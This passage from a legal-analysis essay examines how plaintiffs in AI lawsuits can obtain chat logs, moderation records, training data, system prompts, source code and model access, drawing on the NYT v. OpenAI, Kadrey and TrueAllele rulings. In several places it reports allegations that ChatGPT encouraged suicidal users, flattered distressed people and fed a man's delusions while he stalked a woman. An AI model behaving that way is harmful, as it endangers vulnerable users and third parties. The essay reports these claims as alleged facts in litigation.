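Both judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but found that three safeguards protected it well enough. The sample was a tiny part of the archive, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order limited who could see the logs and what they could do with them.

OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an appeals court decision about government wiretaps in an insider-trading case. Stein considered the comparison weak because wiretaps record people secretly and perhaps illegally, while ChatGPT's users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI. He also found no legal authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

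OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself failed partly because of its own defence. The company argues that its use of the articles is fair use, an exception to copyright. Conversations that copy nothing were also relevant because they could help it show this. Likewise, if a lab told a jury that its chatbot almost never encourages suicide, its harmless conversations would become relevant because the jury would need them to judge that claim. A search by the lab would also be hard to check. Distressed people often avoid words such as "suicide", so a list of search terms would miss many of their conversations.

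Stein's decision is a limited precedent. He asked only whether Wang's rulings were "clearly erroneous" or "contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Another judge could weigh privacy differently without contradicting him, particularly where the conversations concern mental illness.

A harm suit would probably need fewer logs. If 1 conversation in 2,000 concerned suicide (an invented figure), a random sample of 2 million conversations would contain about 1,000 on the subject, enough to estimate the rate of harmful answers in them to within about 3 percentage points. The sample would also show how the chatbot treats distressed people who are not trying to trick it, which red-team results do not show.

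### What de-identification can remove

OpenAI produced the 20 million logs in December 2025 after an AI tool had made 19 billion redactions. At a hearing in January, Wang put this at more than a thousand redactions per log and called the data "unusable". A week before the end of fact discovery, OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say this version still hides many of their own names and web addresses, which they need to search for.

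In a lawsuit over harm, heavy redaction could remove the most important facts. The user's age affects what the chatbot should have said. The date shows which version of the model was in use. A friend's name may show that a threat was about a real person. If OpenAI also removes the information linking one person's conversations, an expert can't tell whether the chatbot's answers got worse over several weeks.

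A judge can reduce these losses by ordering OpenAI to replace names with consistent labels, give age ranges, keep the dates, and assign each user a random code. These details make it somewhat easier to identify users, so the protective order matters more.

### The 88 million logs and the unprepared witness

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to protect users' identities. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, quotes the order. The logged conversations took place before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They therefore show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter.

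The order followed a deposition of Vinnie Monaco, an employee OpenAI had chosen as its corporate representative to testify about its efforts to prevent copying, including an internal programme called Project Giraffe. Wang's *Opinion & Order re* (2026) explains why his testimony was inadequate. He had spent two to five hours preparing for three topics and had spoken only to lawyers. He could not estimate how many evaluations OpenAI had run on its filter. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times.

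A corporate representative does not need to know everything, but if the company prepares him properly and he still cannot answer a question, the company can be held to that lack of knowledge at trial. Wang found that OpenAI had not prepared Monaco properly and that its lawyer's objections had obstructed the questioning. The parties agreed to question him for another three and a half hours on 8 April. Wang postponed any decision on sanctions, but warned that she might recommend treating certain answers as OpenAI's admissions.

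A plaintiff in a harm suit could easily run into the same problem. Safety work at a lab involves many people, and a witness who has read a few meeting notes may be unable to say how many suicide evaluations the company ran or who saw the results. Plaintiffs can cite Wang's opinion for a fairly detailed standard of preparation. They can best protect themselves by listing the topics narrowly, so that the company cannot say it did not expect the question.

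### When a company must keep evidence, and what happens if it does not

A company must start preserving relevant evidence when it knows of a lawsuit or should expect one. It must then suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy that evidence. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. Losing or destroying evidence after that point is called spoliation.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. The judge first decides whether the company had a duty to preserve the data, whether it lost the data by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and whether the other side could restore or replace the data from another source. If the data can be restored or replaced, the rule provides no remedy.

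If the data can't be recovered and its loss has harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". For example, the judge might stop the company from using the part of the data that survives, or let both sides tell the jury about the loss.

A judge can impose the harshest measures only with proof that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Even gross carelessness is not enough. These measures are telling jurors that they may or must assume the lost data was bad for the company, and deciding the whole case against it. In the federal appeals circuit that includes New York, the plaintiff must show that the company more likely than not had this intent (*Hoffer v. Tellone*, 2025). Companies rarely write down such an intention, so judges usually have to infer it from events, such as deletions that continued after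 a warning.

A lab that deletes chats at its users' request has an innocent explanation, so it is hard to prove that it meant to destroy evidence. But if the deletion violates a court order, a judge can punish the lab under Rule 37(b) without finding that intent, and can even treat a disputed fact as proved. Plaintiffs therefore gain a lot by obtaining a preservation order early.

Most of the chatbot death suits are in California's state courts, where the rules differ. California's code generally protects a company that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of its computers. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable, not just possible. If a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence, California's standard jury instructions also let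 jurors conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party.

It may be hard to say when a lab should foresee a lawsuit over a particular user. OpenAI may not learn of a suicide until the family contacts it, and by then the 30 days may have passed. The family should therefore write to the company at once, naming the account and asking it to preserve everything. The family also has a duty to preserve evidence, so nobody should wipe the phone or delete anything from the account.

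### The publishers' sanctions motion

On 9 July 2026 the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for what they described as two years of obstruction. Much of the testimony behind the publishers' accusations is blacked out in the public version, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, so outsiders cannot check it.

The publishers' most serious accusation is that OpenAI hid its ability to search its own data. In September 2024, OpenAI's lawyer told the court that the company had no tools to search the training datasets efficiently. In May 2025, Monaco swore that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say that Monaco's second deposition proved both statements false. By their account, OpenAI had collected 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023, and the Project Giraffe team had built tools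 to search them.

OpenAI's statements might still be literally true, because searching 78 million conversations that engineers have already prepared is much easier than searching tens of billions of compressed ones. In February 2026 OpenAI said it could not search "all its outputs for any training data", which is a broader task than looking for one newspaper's articles in the prepared collection. The publishers call this sort of distinction "semantic gamesmanship". Even if the statements were true, OpenAI could have mentioned the collection during the eight months the parties spent negotiating over a sample.

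The publishers also accuse OpenAI of destroying evidence:

- They say that it deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations after the Times sued, and went on deleting after Wang's order of May 2025.
- They say that it deleted almost all the logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.
- They say that it compressed tens of billions of other logs, which made them unsearchable.
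- They say that more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations disappeared before OpenAI produced them, and that it substituted others. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error".

The accusation about compression looks weaker than the others. Rule 37(e) covers only lost data, and compressed logs are harder to use but not lost, because OpenAI retrieved and decompressed logs to create the sample of 20 million. The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample. That figure appears too high, since 731,402 is less than 4% of 20 million.

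Even a small gap can matter if the missing conversations differ from the rest. If 5% of a sample is missing, and surviving conversations with a harmful answer make up 1% of the original sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. People may be especially likely to delete conversations about suicide or violence, so a plaintiff alleging harm would have good reason to worry about such a gap.

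The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings and to make OpenAI pay their costs. The finding on copying would establish much of what they would otherwise have to prove at trial.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), it accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had based their motion on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events. OpenAI had also told the publishers in May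 that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing a request to produce the conversations.

The two sides have disagreed about lost data before. The publishers complained in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from a machine the publishers were using to inspect training data. OpenAI replies in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had asked for a change of setup that wiped folders on a temporary drive, and that no actual data was lost. It also accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

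No ruling on the July motion appears to have been made public as of early December 2026, so the claims of deliberate concealment and destruction remain unproven. Wang's findings about Monaco's first deposition and her criticism of the redactions are the court's own conclusions.

### One user's conversations

Lawsuits over harm usually start with a single user's account, which makes discovery much simpler. The plaintiff doesn't need a sample of other users' conversations, and removing names from the logs would be pointless because everyone knows whose they are. If the user has died and his family is suing, they can hardly object on his behalf to disclosing the logs.

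Even if the family can open the account, they should ask the lab for its copy, which may include deleted chats, details the chatbot stored in its memory, a record of which model version wrote each answer, and any safety warnings attached to messages. Some chats may be missing from both copies, because ChatGPT has a "Temporary Chat" setting for conversations that users do not want to keep. OpenAI told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so a plaintiff may need a witness to explain them.

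Privacy is a stronger objection when the user is not the plaintiff. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that four days later Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for the time being and to give her lawyers copies of his chat logs by 17 April. This was an emergency ruling based on an alleged danger to her life, so other judges may not act as quickly.

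A lab might also cite the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally prevents companies that carry or store the public's messages from giving the contents to private litigants. It is doubtful whether the Act protects chatbot logs, because the lab's own product is one side of the conversation, so the lab is not just carrying messages between other people.

### Flags, human reviews and bans

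Moderation records can show whether anyone at the lab knew what a user had typed, which chat logs alone don't show. The woman in the San Francisco case alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. She says a member of the safety team reviewed the account the next day, decided that suspending it was a mistake and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. She also says OpenAI failed to act when she reported him.

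OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. Both versions of events could be true if OpenAI meant the situation her lawyers described. The moderation records should show what the company knew in August. Her lawyers would want the original flag, the messages that triggered it, the part of the conversation the reviewer opened, the instructions the reviewer was following, and the reason for restoring the account. They would also want her abuse report and any record of who read it.

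An automated flag that nobody read is fairly weak proof that the company knew of a danger, though it shows that the company could have found out. A human review is much stronger proof, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as the company's knowledge. A reviewer who missed the danger might still have made a reasonable mistake. If the reviewer saw only one alarming sentence, without the names, the fault may lie in the system that selected it.

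The lab's best defence is that most flags are false alarms. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is planning violence, and the system catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. A reviewer who restores most accounts may therefore be doing the job well. The plaintiff can respond by comparing this account with others that the same team restored or kept closed. De-identified records of other users would be enough for this comparison.

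A flag raised before the harm can help prove that the lab should have acted, but a ban imposed afterwards shows little about what the lab knew earlier. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account before the attack, so the records behind that ban can help show what the company knew in time to act.

### Models that no longer run

Even if all the conversations were preserved, the model that produced them may be unavailable. Labs update chatbots often and eventually withdraw older models. By the time an expert joins the case, the current chatbot may answer the same question quite differently.

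A lab may still have a model's weights after withdrawing the model from the public. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. A lab would struggle to argue in a wrongful death case that this is too expensive. Running the model again costs much more, but the lab can keep the files without running them.

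To recreate what the user saw, an expert would need not only the model's weights but also the system prompt, the safety filters, the user's stored memories, the software that ran the model and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. The lab may have changed each of these on a different date, so a preservation letter should name all of them and give the dates of the user's conversations. Even a perfect copy may not produce the same answer twice, but the expert could estimate how likely the original answer was by asking many times.

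Apart from any record-keeping law, a lab has no general duty to keep an old model until the lab should expect a lawsuit over that model. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, that point came no later than August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued over it. If a lab deleted a model after such a suit, Rule 37(e) would apply in federal court as it does to deleted chats. The lab could argue that old test results and logs replace the missing model. An expert could use them to see what the model did in the recorded conversations, but could not change one instruction and see whether the model would have given a safer answer.

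In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a driver sued over an airbag, but the crashed car was repaired after his side had examined it and before General Motors could inspect it. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case because General Motors had lost the best evidence for its defence. In a chatbot case, the plaintiff is more likely to lose evidence this way, because the AI lab usually controls the only copy of its model.

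## Can a court get training data, system prompts and source code?

Chat logs show what a model did, but a plaintiff who alleges a design defect also has to say what was wrong with the design. The evidence for that is in the training data, the system prompts, and the source code of the software around the model. Courts have ordered labs to produce training data when the plaintiff could name a dataset and connect it to a claim. They have been more reluctant to order source code. System prompts should be the easiest of the three to obtain, because they are short and record how the company told its product to behave.

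### Training data

A lab trains a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, the lab uses much smaller sets of example answers and human ratings to teach the model how to respond to people.

Post-training data is more useful than pre-training data to a family suing over a suicide. If the raters preferred answers that agreed with distressed users, the family would have a concrete explanation for the chatbot's behaviour. Pre-training data taken from much of the web includes both forums that encourage suicide and leaflets that try to prevent it, so finding either does not explain a particular answer.

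Most rulings so far come from copyright suits, where the copying is itself the alleged wrong, so the plaintiffs can show relevance more easily than a family could. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors asked for "English Colang", a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. They described it as web pages that "very likely" contained their writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025). OpenAI offered only the documents longer than 20,000 words, according to the law firm Debevoise's bulletin *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). The authors replied that this would miss some copies of their work.

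On 28 January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset in its original format. He rejected OpenAI's argument that this posed too many security problems (Atkins, *OpenAI Must Hand Over GPT-4 Dataset In Authors' IP Fight*, 2025). But he let the company keep the dataset's size and technical details sealed, and told the parties to write a new security protocol. *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025) mentions that the authors' lawyers had found the data hard to navigate under the agreed inspection rules, which may be one reason he ordered full production. A harm plaintiff would have an even better reason to reject a cut-off by length, because forum posts and example conversations are short.

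The authors had less success with Microsoft, which was not a party to their case. In March, Illman (2025) refused to make Microsoft produce more than it had already agreed to, namely its agreements with OpenAI and its contracts since 2019 for access to training text.

**Inspection on the lab's own machines.** OpenAI let lawyers for the newspapers suing it in New York search its training data for the newspapers' articles, but did not send them the data. The lawyers worked on two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a company's servers. Cen and colleagues report that the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when one machine lost their programs and search results. Each side blames the other for the loss. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folders and file names. The publishers said they could no longer rely on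 it to trace where their articles had gone.

The publishers also tried to make OpenAI do the searching by sending it requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million of them and refused to answer until the publishers negotiated. It later agreed to do more of the searching itself.

The parties agreed on two automatic searches. One looks for the publishers' web addresses. The other breaks each article into overlapping sequences of six words and looks for those, so an article of 1,000 words produces 995 sequences. Both searches can miss a paraphrase on somebody else's website. The six-word search can also produce false matches on common phrases such as "at the end of the day".

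A plaintiff suing over harm could use the same methods to answer a narrow question, such as whether a lab trained its model on a particular pro-suicide forum. The methods would be little help in tracing a general habit like flattery, which the model could have learned from thousands of unrelated texts or from the raters.

**Fine-tuning data.** *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also concerns copyright but is a more useful precedent for a plaintiff suing over harm. Authors suing Meta over its Llama models had requested all documents about measures to stop the models from reproducing copyrighted text. In January 2025, Judge Thomas Hixson held that this request covered the fine-tuning data for a safety category Meta called "Intellectual Property" and ordered Meta to produce that data.

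Hixson refused a further request for data from Meta's other safety categories, which included suicide and self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and violent crimes. Both of his reasons concerned how the authors had framed their requests, though a lab may cite the ruling as a refusal to order suicide-related training data. The authors had asked for books taken from "shadow" datasets, a term Meta could not be expected to interpret, and the safety topics had nothing to do with their original request, which was about copyright. A family could adapt that request to ask for all documents about measures to stop the model from encouraging self-harm. By Hixson's reasoning, that should cover the fine-tuning data on the subject, and probably the filters and system prompts too.

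Fine-tuning data can be small enough for people to read. Hixson quoted a paper in which Meta said it had stopped collecting example answers for Llama 2 after 27,540. One person spending a minute on each would need about 460 hours. Newer models probably use far more examples, but an expert could start with a single safety category.

Hixson refused to order Meta to produce the raw material for its fine-tuning datasets. He relied on the same paper, in which Meta said it had set aside millions of examples from other companies and used fewer, better ones. Cen and colleagues object that he turned Meta's description of a decision about quality into a finding about burden. They have a point, because the passage he quoted doesn't estimate what it would cost to produce the examples. In a harm case, the discarded examples could show that a lab had rejected cautious answers to suicidal users. A request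 for a sample of the discarded examples on that subject, with the instructions for choosing between examples, would be much harder to refuse than a request for millions of examples on every subject.

An earlier ruling in the case also shows why requests need careful drafting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to make Meta produce all its copies of copyrighted works. The authors' written request had covered only material used in training, and the lawsuit was about training the Llama models, not every infringement Meta might have committed.

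Meta's internal discussion of its data also mattered. Its corporate representative had testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books. A former employee's download logs surfaced in April 2025. The plaintiffs then followed a hyperlink in one of Meta's documents to an internal database of training data approvals, which Meta had never searched. According to Cen and colleagues, it showed that Meta's policy team had recommended against training on such sites. The court allowed further discovery in November 2025, five months after ruling for Meta on the main copyright question.

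A plaintiff suing over harm should therefore request the approval records along with the training data. A dataset full of bad advice shows what the model learned from, but the approval records may include an employee's written objection to using that dataset, which would show that someone at the company saw the problem.

### System prompts and written behaviour rules

In a harm case, a system prompt could prove what the company told the model to do, such as keep a conversation going or suggest a helpline. It can also show that a safer design was available at almost no cost, because adding a sentence to a prompt is far cheaper than training a new model.

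The plaintiff needs the version of the system prompt that was in use during the user's conversations. A lab can change a system prompt in minutes without changing the model or its name. Suppose that on 3 March a lab removed an instruction to suggest a break during long conversations, a user died on 12 March, and the lab restored the instruction on 20 March. The current prompt would include the instruction, and only the dated earlier versions would show that it was missing when the user died.

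These dates also affect what the jury may hear. The restoration on 20 March came after the death, so the federal rule on later repairs limits how the family can use it. That limit does not apply to the February version, which the lab adopted before the death. The family could use that version to show that the safeguard was possible and that the lab had chosen to remove it.

Even asking for the system prompt from the right date may not be enough, because software often assembles the prompt at the start of a conversation from several pieces, such as general instructions, the date and stored facts about the user. Labs also run experiments in which some users get different instructions. A good request would ask for the complete text that the model received in the user's conversations. If the lab did not store that text, the plaintiff would need the template, its change history and a record of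 any experiments that included the user's account.

A lab would struggle to argue that producing a system prompt is burdensome, since it is only a few pages of text. The lab could claim that the prompt is a trade secret, but some developers already publish theirs. Anthropic, for example, posts dated versions of the main system prompts for its Claude apps. Cen and colleagues give the example of a rejected applicant suing over automated hiring, and they include the employer's input prompt in the minimum access the applicant may need.

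A lab may publish one set of rules for its model's behaviour, give more detailed instructions to the people who rate the model's answers, and write a third set for the software that grades them, and these can differ. If the published rules said the model should discourage self-harm, but the lab instructed raters to mark down any answer that interrupted a role-play, those instructions would be better evidence of how the lab trained the model. To assess the Raines' claim that OpenAI loosened its rules on suicide, a court would therefore need the internal versions as well as the public ones.

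Neither prompts nor rules prove what the model did, because models sometimes ignore their instructions, particularly late in a long conversation. A company's own rules do not set the legal standard of care. Judges generally let a jury consider a company's violation of its own rules as evidence of negligence, but the company can reply that those rules were stricter than the law requires.

### Source code

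Source code could show which safeguards existed and how they worked together. Suppose a chatbot's software gives every message a self-harm score between 0 and 1, and displays a helpline number when a score passes 0.9. The code might reveal that the software scored each message separately, so a conversation could slowly become more dangerous without any single message scoring high enough to display the number. The code would not explain why the model wrote a particular answer, because that depends mainly on the model's weights.

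A request for "source code" may also miss important settings, such as thresholds and on/off switches, which engineers often keep in separate configuration files so they can change them quickly. The change history, where programmers record what they changed and often why, may be more useful than the code itself and is much easier for a lawyer to read.

In January 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Texas, Hal Ray, refused to order OpenAI to produce its code. X Corp. and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, are suing Apple and OpenAI over the deal that made ChatGPT the only AI chatbot built into the iPhone's operating system. They said they needed the code to show that Apple could have integrated their chatbot, Grok, as well.

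Ray gave two reasons in *X Corp. v. Apple Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026). He found that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and that producing it would be disproportionate even if it were relevant. He required a party seeking such sensitive material to show first that it had tried to get the information it needed without the code, and the plaintiffs had not shown this.

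OpenAI had made this refusal easier by producing technical documents that describe the interfaces connecting ChatGPT to the iPhone. It had also offered either to agree that neither side would use the code as evidence or to give up any argument that the code made integration infeasible. The same judge later ordered Apple to produce documents about its deal to use Google's Gemini model in Siri, 9to5Mac reports, so he was not protecting commercial secrets in general.

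A bereaved family would have a stronger case for relevance. If they allege that the chatbot lacked a working safeguard, the code for that safeguard bears directly on their claim. They also don't compete with OpenAI, so the company has less reason to fear how they would use the code. But Ray's second reason would still apply, so a family should first request the design documents, depose the engineers and identify a specific question that remains unanswered. His ruling does not bind other judges, though labs will cite it.

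The suit against UnitedHealth over its care-prediction algorithm, which is closer to the chatbot suits, had a similar result. The patients' families obtained an order for documents about how the company designed, approved and used the tool, including whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The judge refused to order disclosure of the underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines, according to Cen and colleagues. That ruling suits a contract claim, which depends on who made the decisions. The families would have a stronger argument for getting the code if they claimed that the software itself was defective.

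Courts sometimes allow access. Debevoise notes that in the *New York Times* case, the court permitted discovery into ChatGPT's source code in a secure room with no internet connection. In a suit over Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, a judge rejected the contractors' claim that their decision rules were trade secrets. The state's auditor had reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings, and 93% involved no actual fraud.

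### The DNA software cases

Criminal courts have dealt with demands for secret code for more than a decade. TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program, analyses DNA mixtures too complex for ordinary methods. It estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person had. Defendants have repeatedly asked for the source code to check how the program calculates this estimate.

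Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to the code, and courts declined to order access in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence made little apparent difference. Under the older *Frye* test, which depends on whether scientists in the field generally accept a method, courts refused in 12 of 13 cases. Under the *Daubert* test, which also considers whether anyone can test the method and how often it is wrong, they refused in three of four, though four cases are too few for a useful comparison.

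The count of 21 also overstates how often judges examined the question for themselves. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court relied on studies by Mark Perlin, TrueAllele's creator, to decide that scientists could validate the program without seeing its code. Later courts cited that decision, and then each other. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's Appellate Division called the result a "house of cards".

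Pickett faced a murder charge after a shooting in Jersey City. The software TrueAllele had linked him to DNA on a gun and a ski mask. The trial judge refused him the source code, but the appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access, under a protective order, to the code of the version used in his case and the related records of testing, bugs and changes. A defendant must show a "particularized need" for this material. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, whether the court can protect the company's secrets, and anything unusual about the case.

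Cybergenetics had offered a strictly supervised inspection in which the reviewer could take only handwritten notes. The program has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that a person would need more than eight years to read and understand it. Pickett's expert also wanted to run the program, not just read its code. The judges agreed that the company's terms would prevent a meaningful review.

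They were also unimpressed by the 36 validation studies the prosecution cited. Perlin had written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly carried out the method Perlin described.

The best evidence that reading the code matters came from another DNA program, FST, which New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. FST had also passed validation studies, but after a federal judge ordered the code disclosed, reviewers found that the program silently dropped some DNA data from its calculation, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. No published description of the program mentioned this step.

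A third program, STRmix, offers weaker support. The New Jersey judges cited errors in its code but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before anyone found them by reading the code. For some faults, running a program on well-chosen examples may therefore work as well as reading its code. STRmix's developer also complained that some of the briefs supporting Pickett contained incorrect statements about the software (STRmix, 2021).

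The refusal rate in these cases is a poor guide to how courts would rule in a lawsuit over a chatbot. The defendants sought an outside company's code, and judges asked only whether the defendants needed it to challenge an expert. In a chatbot suit, the lab is the defendant and its product is the subject of the case. The New Jersey judges noted that civil courts often order disclosure of source code under a protective order. But they relied heavily on Pickett's right to a fair criminal trial, which a plaintiff seeking money does not have.

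Their reasoning would help a family most if the lab used its own software as evidence. Suppose the lab's expert told the jury that an automated classifier had found harmful answers in only 0.01% of conversations. The family could argue, as Pickett did, that they cannot question the expert properly without seeing how the classifier works.

### A proposed test for access

Under existing rules, a judge can resolve the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, as Hixson did in *Kadrey*. He required the plaintiffs to show only that the search was worthwhile, writing that plaintiffs are "not required to prove their case on the merits" to obtain discovery.

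The authors in that case could do so because Meta had published papers about its training methods and one of its engineers had testified about them. Pickett could point to the errors in FST because a judge had earlier ordered its disclosure. The Catch-22 is therefore most serious for the first plaintiffs to sue over a system that the company has published little about.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test to make these decisions more consistent. In the first step, the judge compares what each side has in the seven areas where AI companies hold the advantage, such as models, logs and expertise. The request fails if the plaintiff can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

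In the second step, the judge works out the minimum access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the basis of the claim, and uses this as a baseline. A request passes if

benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline.

The benefit is to the plaintiff, and the risk is to the company. In the third step, the company may offer a substitute if it is just as useful for proving the point and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk.

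Suppose a family alleges that a chatbot encourages suicidal users. The baseline is permission to send test messages to the version their son used, which the judge scores at 6 for benefit and 2 for risk, a ratio of 3. The family also wants de-identified logs of other users' conversations about suicide. The judge scores these at 8 and 2, so the request passes because its ratio of 4 is above the baseline. The model's weights score 9 for both benefit and risk, because a leak would be disastrous for the company. That request fails because its ratio is only 1.

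The test's result depends entirely on the scores, and it is unclear how a judge would arrive at them. The scores can use any consistent unit, including money. The test measures benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. For a large model's weights, that would be the enormous cost of training a similar model, even if the weights would prove nothing in the case. Private conversations have no such price because the plaintiff could not recreate them.

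Risk is just as hard to measure. It depends on the value of a secret and the chance of a leak, and the company knows more than anyone else about both. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance of a leak from a 1% chance, but if the secret is worth $1 billion, the risk is $1 million in the first case and $10 million in the second.

A more basic problem is that almost no further request can pass when the baseline risk is close to zero. Suppose the version the son used is still available to the public, so letting the family test it adds almost no risk. If the judge lowers the baseline risk from 2 to 0.5, the baseline ratio rises from 3 to 12. The request for logs, with its ratio of 4, now fails, although the logs are as useful and as safe as before. The family could still send test messages, but these would not show how often the chatbot had harmed real users or what the company knew.

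Rule 26 avoids this flaw because the judge weighs the benefit of each request against its own burden. The logs, with a benefit of 8 and a burden of 2, would pass easily. The weights, with 9 for both, would not clearly fail, since the burden does not outweigh the benefit. With these numbers, a plaintiff would do better under the existing rule than under a test meant to help such plaintiffs.

The order of the steps also matters. A secure room might reduce the risk of disclosing the weights from 9 to 2, which would raise their ratio to 4.5. But safeguards come up only in the third step, and a request that fails the second never reaches it. A plaintiff facing this test should therefore include the safeguards in the original request.

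The third step also assumes that one kind of access can replace another, which is only sometimes true. The technical documents that OpenAI produced in the iPhone case probably revealed more about integration than its code would have. But no description of FST would have revealed the missing DNA data. In Houston, an expert for teachers suing over a secret scoring system got access to the code but couldn't reproduce a single teacher's score, because each score depended on data about all the other teachers and their students. In a discrimination suit against Workday, which makes hiring software, the company offered training data, but the plaintiffs needed records of which applicants the software had rejected.

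The proposal also lets a company withhold material if it accepts an adverse inference, meaning that the jury may assume the material was unfavourable. OpenAI's offer to drop its infeasibility argument in the iPhone case was a milder version of this. A lab in a suicide case might concede that it could have blocked conversations about self-harm. The family would then not have to prove this, but they would have a weaker argument for seeing the code and would lose one of the main grounds for telling the jury about later fixes. Before accepting the concession, their lawyers should check whether they need the code or evidence of the fixes to prove what the lab knew.

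## Can a court order tests on the model or a look inside it?

A court can order a lab to let the other side test its model, although a plaintiff should expect to explain why documents, logs and code are not enough. *Rule 34*, the federal rule on document requests, lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents, data and objects that the other side holds, and a model is data on the lab's computers. California's code has almost identical wording, so the families in the coordinated suits can make the same request. Rule 34 covers only things that already exist. If nobody at OpenAI wrote a report on why ChatGPT gave a certain answer, the company does not have to write one.

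### What Rule 34 allows

A lab would be making a weak objection if it argued that every answer the model gives in a test is a new document. Crash-testing a car also produces new results, and the word "test" would mean very little if a party could obtain only results that already existed.

Labs have a better objection, which is that testing or inspecting a model is intrusive. The committee that extended testing and sampling to electronic data in 2006 wrote that it did not mean to create a "routine right of direct access" to a company's computer systems, though it accepted that some cases might justify such access. In *In re Ford Motor Company* (2003), a federal appeals court overturned an order giving a plaintiff direct access to Ford's databases of customer contacts, because the trial judge had not found that Ford was failing to meet its discovery duties and had set no limits on the searches.

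A plaintiff will therefore do better with a narrow request than with a demand for unrestricted access to the lab's systems. Rule 34 requires a reasonable time, place and manner for any inspection. A good request would name the model version, the expert, the number of test messages and the days of testing.

The access rulings from the copyright cases give plaintiffs little support. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce logs, Judge Illman ordered it to produce a dataset, and Judge Hixson ordered Meta to produce fine-tuning data. None of those orders required a lab to run an old model for an outside expert or hand over its weights. A family would have to argue by analogy to inspections of cars and machinery, where testing the product is routine. It would have one advantage over plaintiffs in those cases, because testing does not damage a model the way it may damage a broken brake.

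### Queries, old versions, activations and weights

The least intrusive form of testing is query access, in which an expert sends the model messages and records the answers. The expert doesn't need a court order for this if the product is still on sale. Before suing OpenAI, The New York Times queried ChatGPT with excerpts from its articles, and it attached the results to its complaint. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get them.

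That reply would be just as useful against a family, so a test record should include the attempts that failed. Lawyers do not always have to disclose them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a district judge held in August 2024 that the plaintiffs' lawyers could keep their unsuccessful prompts confidential, because the choice of prompts revealed their legal thinking. An expert who testifies about test results has much less protection.

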